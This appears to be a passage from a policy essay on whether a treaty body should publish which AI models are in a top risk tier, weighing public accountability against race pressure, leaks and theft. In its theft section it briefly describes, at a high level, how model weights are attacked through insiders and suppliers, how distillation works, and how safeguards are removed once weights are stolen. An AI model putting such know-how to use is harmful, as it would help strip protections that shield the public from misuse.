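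Since the listing, no group outside a state programme is publicly known to have used Novichok agents in an attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because such attacks were already extremely rare. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* warns that Russia may not be the only country interested in them.

### Control lists as shopping lists

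Governments have sometimes restricted a whole list because of what an enemy could learn from it. In 1979 the US Congress ordered the Defense Department to compile the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which covered know-how that could help an adversary's armed forces. The department classified the first full version and published only an outline in October 1980. An unclassified edition followed in 1984.

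A capable intelligence service can work out what to steal without a public list. A complete list would have been useful to Soviet spies, but they didn't depend on one. In the early 1980s Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence documents showing that Soviet officials drew up thousands of requests a year for Western technology.

American officials stated the fear more plainly in December 2010, when WikiLeaks published a secret State Department list of foreign sites important to US security, including undersea cable landings, mines and vaccine factories. Many of the sites were well known, but a State Department spokesman said the list would help groups like al-Qaeda choose targets. On this view, the danger came from having an official judgement of what mattered in one place. A register of top-tier models would also provide such a judgement, even if every model on it was already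 famous.

The closest precedent for an AI register may be American law on dangerous germs and toxins. The government publishes the list of controlled agents and yearly totals. But a 2002 law, passed after someone sent anthrax through the post, bars federal agencies from releasing, under freedom of information law, records that show which laboratory holds which agent. The government thus withholds the information a thief would most need, much as the OPCW withholds most declarations.

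### Theft, imitation and pressure on people

A thief who wants an AI model needs its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, describes 38 ways to attack model weights, including bribing staff and breaking into suppliers. At the time, the industry did not yet have the measures needed to defend against the best-resourced states.

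Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The company said its protections should stop most criminals and many corporate spies, but it did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders. Foreign intelligence services are therefore the attackers most likely to succeed, and they need a register least. Terrorists and ordinary criminals are less able to act on what they would learn from one.

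There are exceptions, especially where a model's partners are easier to attack than its developer. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group of unauthorised users had reached Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems on the day Anthropic announced it. They gained access to the model but, as far as the report showed, did not obtain a copy of its weights. They had learned from the announcement that the model was worth looking for, and attackers could learn the same from a register entry.

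Imitating a model takes less skill than stealing it. A rival sends the model many questions and trains its own system on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it had an interest in publicising the campaigns. Still, its account suggests imitators watch product launches closely and would hardly need a register. They also can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can use.

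An AI company's employees are easier to find than its model weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems. Ding already worked at Google, so he did not need a public list to identify a target. A foreign intelligence service without an insider could use a register entry to decide which company's employees to approach, then find many of their names on professional networking sites.

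Suppliers give attackers another way to reach these people. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some business users from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. Attackers can use such details to send convincing fraudulent messages. A large developer's staff and suppliers already expect to be targeted, but those of a small company that suddenly appeared in the top tier might not.

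### How much would an entry add?

The danger added by a public listing depends mainly on how well a thief could already guess which company had the model. Suppose a thief can make one serious attempt, which has a 10% chance of success if aimed at the right company. With a public entry, the thief would know which company to target.

| Model | Chance of picking the right company without the register | Chance of theft without an entry | Chance of theft with a public entry |
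|---|---|---|---|
| Released, with a system card | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Secret, held by the company most people think is ahead | 80% | 8% | 10% |
| Secret, held by one of four equally likely companies | 25% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Secret, held by a little-known company | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |

These numbers are only illustrations. A well-funded service could attack all four companies at once, and the entry would then help it less. But an entry might attract thieves who would not otherwise have tried. The added danger lasts only from the listing until the launch if the developer later sells the model, but it could last as long as the model is worth stealing if the model stays inside the company.

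Top-tier status might also bring stricter security rules. Suppose they halve the chance that an attempted theft succeeds, to 5%. With a public entry, the risk of theft is then 5% in every row. That is lower than before for the company everybody already suspects, but twice the original risk for one of four equally likely companies. If the regulator imposed the same rules in confidence, the risks would be 4% and 1.25% respectively. Publishing the name therefore adds protection only if public pressure makes the company follow the rules better.

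Listing only a released model's name and tier probably adds almost no risk if the developer publishes a full system card. It would add more if the developer had published little about the model's dangerous capabilities. If two companies had models in the same official tier and one had much weaker security, a thief would have good reason to attack that company.

### Naming the danger

A register could list a model only as top-tier, or it could add that the model qualified because of its abilities in biology or cybersecurity. The added detail would be more useful to the public, but it would also show a group interested in biological weapons which model to steal or trick. System cards often give this information already for released models. For a secret model, naming the hazard could be more dangerous than naming the company, because it would also confirm that AI had reached that level in biology.

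Scientists have faced a smaller version of this choice. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues reported that software built to find medicines could be repurposed to design toxic molecules, and had proposed tens of thousands within six hours. They published the warning but withheld the molecules. In Bostrom's terms, they accepted an idea hazard and an attention hazard to alert other scientists, but avoided most of the data hazard.

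Computer security experts often defend this kind of openness. When a researcher reports a software flaw, the maker can send a patch to millions of machines. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), explain why disclosure may work less well for AI research. They ask whether attackers would have learned the information anyway, how well attackers and defenders can each use it, whether an effective defence exists, and how easily that defence can spread. AI can be used to exploit people and institutions, which are hard to patch. For example, no software update can stop people from believing a convincing fake video.

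Their argument is about published research, and a register entry would give attackers and defenders much less useful information. Unlike a report of a software flaw, an entry doesn't tell defenders what to fix. Defenders would gain far more from using the model to find flaws before attackers do, as Anthropic's selected partners could with Mythos.

Biology is harder, because new vaccines and treatments can take months or years to develop and distribute. Fairly few defenders could act quickly on a warning. They are mainly companies that make DNA to order, which can screen for suspicious requests, and health agencies, which can prepare for an outbreak. A government could warn them directly without publicly revealing which company holds the model.

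## What could be published, to whom and when?

A treaty body could release different information to different readers at different times. For example, it could give inspectors a model's test results immediately, publish the number of top-tier models a month later, and name the company only when the model launches. The main published proposals for AI registries already give some readers more information than others, and they withhold much of it from the public.

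### Registries for governments

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that governments register generative models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published the proposal. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

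The draft EU AI Act would have put details of such models in a public database. The proposal for a confidential register, by contrast, aimed to protect trade secrets and so encourage innovation, and it left open whether the public should learn more later. The trade-secret objection has less force against the list in the final Act, which could consist of names alone.

A year later, a longer proposal, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), also favoured limiting access to approved officials, but for more reasons. Test results could show attackers how to misuse a model, the locations of data centres could attract saboteurs, and shared data could push developers into a race. A private registry would also meet less resistance from AI companies and raise fewer legal problems. The proposal draws a comparison with the EU's register of industrial chemicals, which publishes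 a substance's classification and labelling but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process confidential.

Both proposals keep the contents of the file secret, but registration itself has to be public, at least for models on sale, so that customers who may use only registered models can find out which ones they are. McKernon and colleagues therefore propose a public portal where anyone could check whether a particular model is registered. Elsewhere they recommend a searchable public database that gives each model an identifier. The difference matters if a developer registers a model before announcing it, because a competitor could find the model by browsing a list but would have to guess its name to find it through a search box.

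They also suggest a stamp or logo that developers of registered models could show the public. Since only models above the current frontier would have to register, the stamp would indicate both compliance and an advanced model, which would help companies with their marketing. Developers would have to register a model only before deploying it publicly, so the registry could miss a powerful model used only internally.

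### Telling competitors but not the public

Under a third proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), rival companies would learn much more than the public. Only governments would learn about a developer's model designs, computing resources and upcoming training runs. Governments, participating developers and selected outside experts would receive safety test results, incident reports, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards. Developers would receive information only if they contributed their own.

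This division protects trade secrets better than it limits race pressure. Evidence that a model can find unknown software flaws would count as information about risk, so it would go to the companies most able to respond by speeding up their own development. Kolt and colleagues expect reporting to reduce race pressure, because outsiders could check safety claims and careless developers would have to invest more in precautions. The race experiment described earlier gives some support for sharing evidence of care, but none for sharing evidence of capability.

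Kolt and colleagues propose removing the developer's name from some damaging reports before other companies see them, while still giving the name to governments. They admit that readers might work out the name from the tests described. Competitors can also guess better than the public because each can rule itself out. If four companies are equally likely to have built a model, a member of the public has a 25% chance of guessing the right one, but each of the three companies that didn't build it has a 33% chance. If only two companies are plausible, the public's chance is 50%, but the company that didn't build the model would know that the other did. Companies could use the same reasoning on a published count of top-tier models.

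Kolt and colleagues leave the timing of disclosure open. Developers might report a set number of days before release or when a model crosses a capability threshold, and governments might receive the reports before competitors do. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter companies from testing thoroughly. In a tier system, a company could avoid the top tier by not running the test that would put its model there, so the treaty would have to make the test compulsory or let inspectors run it.

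These proposals agree on confidentiality, but they are not independent. Hadfield co-wrote all three and had advised OpenAI since 2018, and several of the reporting proposal's authors worked at Google DeepMind. Their agreement is useful evidence of what some well-informed people close to the industry thought practical, but none of the proposals tested how rivals or thieves would respond.

### What developers may leave out

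Developers already publish safety documents with parts removed. Under California's rules, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

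Europe's voluntary code of practice requires less public disclosure. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers that sign the code have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the measure doesn't require them to mark or explain what they removed. They don't have to publish a model report if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model.

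The European regulator can see more, however. Developers keep detailed descriptions of a model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after it reaches the market, and must give them to the AI Office on request. European officials therefore have a clearer right to read a document, although Californian readers get a better idea of what is missing from it.

In both places the developer decides what to cut, and neither text requires an official to approve the cuts before publication. A treaty could have inspectors who have read the full report certify that the public summary is fair. This would reveal nothing more about the model, but it would make it harder for a company to remove an embarrassing result by calling it a security risk.

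A redacted report can also reveal a model's class. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. A developer that publishes a model report under that chapter shows that it places the model in the top European class, whatever it redacts.

Outside evaluators can see much more than the public under the code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must follow strict confidentiality rules. A developer may go without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts, or if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe. Treaty inspectors would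 need a right of access that didn't depend on the developer's search for evaluators.

Reporting deadlines also vary. The European code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to officials, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California lets a developer send summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If a model became dangerous the day after one summary, a close competitor could catch up before the model appeared in the next.

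From January 2027, California will also produce a yearly report with anonymized and combined information about critical safety incidents. This is the closest any existing rule comes to a public count. The report covers only incidents, so a dangerous model that had caused none would not add to the total.

### What nuclear inspectors publish

The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes findings on compliance without ranking states by nuclear ability. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and places. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only about the material they had declared. It named Morocco as a state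 receiving the stronger finding for the first time.

The agency also publishes totals, such as more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). The agency sometimes publicly declines to judge, as when it reported to its General Conference that it could no longer draw a conclusion about states that still used an outdated form of a protocol for countries with little nuclear material.

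A country with a small nuclear programme can receive the same finding as one with dozens of reactors, so the stronger finding doesn't single out the most capable countries. An AI treaty could copy this by publishing whether a company's declarations were complete and its safeguards had passed inspection, without giving the tier of any model. A rival deciding whether to keep to an agreed pace needs to know that the other company is complying, and it could learn this from such a finding without learning who was ahead.

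Readers can easily misunderstand a missing finding. In a statement on the results for 2025, the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, regretted that the International Atomic Energy Agency again could not draw the stronger conclusion for Ukraine. Conditions outside Ukraine's control had kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material, but the inspectors had found no sign of a weapons risk. Similarly, an AI company might lack a verified status only because the regulator was short of inspectors, so the company's register entry should give the reason.

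AI safeguards would also be harder to verify than nuclear safeguards. Inspectors can measure and seal nuclear material, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. There is no equally settled test of whether a model's protections against misuse will hold. A "verified" mark for AI would therefore have to show what inspectors had checked and when.

### Making the top tier less attractive

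Duties that increase with each tier have the best supporting evidence, which comes from the banks and the Chinese supercomputing centres. Those cases also showed that heavier duties can make a label less accurate as well as less attractive.

The evidence for leaving out ranks within a tier is more indirect. The World Bank's ranking and Kaggle's leaderboard both encouraged competition, so an alphabetical list would remove one thing to compete for, though developers would still compete to get onto the list. Independent groups would also keep publishing rankings, and in the race model described earlier, publishing only the tier was more dangerous on average than publishing exact figures.

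Neutral tier names might make the top tier less prestigious, but this is conjecture. "Class D" sounds less impressive than "Critical", and a treaty should probably avoid calling its most dangerous class "Tier 1", which usually means the best. But investors seem to have valued the designation "systemically important bank" despite its plain name. If O'Neill is right that prestige depends on a clear line between success and failure, people will learn which class is at the top whatever it is called.

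The idea that showing safeguards beside capability would help is also conjecture, although the race experiment makes it more plausible. An entry might read "Class D, weight security verified in May, misuse controls awaiting inspection". This would let a cautious company distinguish itself from a careless one. Rivals might then compete to pass inspections, but they might also learn to pass without becoming safer, much as a country could improve its World Bank score on paper.

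Publishing a poor safeguard status would also alert thieves to the weakness. The regulator could publish only successful inspections, but readers would soon treat a blank as a failure. Delaying the whole entry until inspectors had dealt with the weakness would be safer, but it would leave the public uninformed for longer.

### A rival three months behind

Suppose company A's unreleased model passes the top-tier tests on 1 March, and A plans to launch it on 1 September. Company B expects to reach the same level on 1 June and doesn't know how far A has got. In every design except complete secrecy, A must declare the model to inspectors within days, and the inspectors don't share the declaration with other governments. A public count comes out on 1 April, and verifying A's safeguards takes two months. The next table compares what four kinds of reader would learn.

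| Design | Rival B | Thief | Public | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete secrecy | Hears only rumours, may hurry on a guess | Has to guess the target | Learns nothing, can't respond | Learns nothing, can't respond |
| Public criteria, confidential declaration | Knows the threshold, can prepare its own tests | Has to guess the target | Knows the threshold, can argue for changing it | Knows A's model and reported results, can visit and demand fixes |
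| Public count, no names | Knows in April that another company is ahead, may identify A and hurry | Knows a target exists, may try several companies | Knows such a model exists, can press for more inspectors | Same as with a confidential declaration |
| Name after six months | Learns of A's lead in September, after catching up | Learns the target in September, after A has had time to improve security | Can question A in September about what it did since March | Can get weaknesses fixed before the name appears |
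| Name once safeguards are verified | Learns in May that A is ahead and has passed inspection, can hurry or match its safeguards | Learns the name of a better-protected target | Can question A from May | Can hold back the entry until A passes |
| Full evidence for inspectors, public summary at launch | Sees an outline of A's tests and safeguards in September, can copy the precautions | Learns the target and type of danger in September | Can compare A's claims with the summary | Can rerun the tests on a version without safeguards |
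| Full publication at once | Learns A's lead and test methods in March, can hurry and imitate | Learns the target and its weaknesses in March | Can check both A and the regulator | Has the full evidence, but so do attackers |

The harm from a rival's reaction depends on how much work the rival has left. Suppose news of A's lead makes B cut its remaining time by a fifth, mostly by testing less. B would finish about 18 days sooner if it heard in March, 12 in April, 6 in May and none in September. The fraction is invented, but OpenAI may have brought GPT-5.2 forward by up to 20 days, which is close to the March figure. The calculation leaves out the possibility that B might react to a later entry by hurrying its next model.

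A six-month delay works here because it is longer than the gap between the companies. If B were nine months behind, A's name would appear while B still had three months of work to do. If the treaty body set each delay to fit the gap, the publication date would reveal how far behind the nearest rival was. A fixed period avoids this. Publication would come earlier if A launched the model or if the model caused a serious incident.

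The delay also has drawbacks. For six months, legislators can't ask A why it is running a dangerous model, and employees can't notice that the model is missing from the list. Hidden progress can also undermine an agreement on pacing. If B trusted the inspectors, they could offset this by telling B that A was complying.

Naming a model only after its safeguards pass inspection would give the public better information than a simple delay, but a company could avoid publicity by failing inspections. A treaty would therefore need a final date for publication. Before that date, inspectors would need the power to make the company secure the weights or suspend work on the model. Otherwise, publishing the entry would draw attention to a poorly protected target.

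Giving inspectors full evidence is the largest improvement over a plain declaration, because they no longer have to rely on A's own results. It is also the most expensive option, because the inspectors would need computing power, specialists and secure facilities. Their copies of A's test results would become another target, but they could reduce that risk by working on A's premises and taking away only their conclusions.

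In this case, sharing evidence confidentially in March and publishing a named summary in September limits both racing and theft more than publishing immediately. This advantage depends on the model being secret. If A had launched it in March, a delay would mostly protect A from awkward questions.

### Leaks and boasts

Confidential reports often reach the press. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) describes a report on Iran that the IAEA had sent confidentially to its members. A few months later Reuters saw another, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). The website Iran Watch hosts the text of a report to the agency's board, IAEA (2026), which quotes letters between inspectors and the Iranian government.

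These are summaries that many diplomats receive, and governments may want to use them against Iran. Their appearance in the press shows that a treaty body can't count on secrecy once it has sent a politically useful report to every member. The agency's detailed inspection data may leak less often.

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many governments receive a declaration. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with ten governments, 30% with 35 (the size of the IAEA's board) and 86% with 193 (the membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention). If an AI treaty gave every member all declarations, as that Convention does, its drafters should assume that the name of a top-tier model will get out.

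A leak can do more harm than planned publication because it is often incomplete. B might learn from a newspaper that A had reached the top tier, but not that A had agreed to delay the launch or passed a security inspection. The treaty body could prepare an accurate public entry as soon as it received a declaration and release it if the news leaked. It could also send most governments only a finding on compliance, and keep the model's name and results with its inspectors.

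Companies can also defeat confidentiality by announcing their own tiers. If a company may do this whenever it likes, it will announce its tier when it needs investors and stay quiet when it fears restrictions. Other strong companies will then have a reason to announce theirs, and people will assume that any company still silent is behind. This process, which economists call unravelling, could turn a confidential system into an incomplete public register, with the strongest companies choosing when to disclose.

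A treaty could forbid companies to advertise their tier before the official entry appeared. American bank supervisors similarly forbid banks to publish their confidential supervisory ratings. But a ban on true statements about an AI model might face a legal challenge in the United States. A company could also still publish impressive test scores without mentioning its tier. Ministers who wanted to celebrate a national success would be even harder to stop.

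California's law deals with part of this problem. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a frontier model's catastrophic risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might break the law by boasting of strong protections after failing a security test, but probably not by publishing an accurate result at a time that suited it.

### Who decides

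A developer that controls publication can hide an embarrassing model and promote a successful one. Its government is tempted to do the same. A rule like the OPCW's, under which a state can usually veto the release of its information, would let the leading AI powers decide what the world learned about them. If all members voted on each entry, a rival government might press for early publication to embarrass a competitor or expose it to sanctions.

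Independent officials would be better placed to decide, but their decisions would be attacked too. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025, for the first time in nearly two decades. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites soon afterwards, and Iran accused the agency's head of bias. The timing doesn't prove that the finding caused the strikes, but officials deciding case by case when to name an AI model would face similar accusations and might delay an entry for fear of the consequences.

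Fixed rules would leave less discretion over when to publish. The treaty could set the publication date in advance and allow a postponement only for a stated reason, such as a security flaw the developer was still repairing. A small panel with no members from the developer's country or its main competitors could approve postponements for 90 days at a time. Each year, the panel could publish the number of postponements and the reasons for them, so that outsiders could see whether a temporary exception was turning into permanent secrecy.
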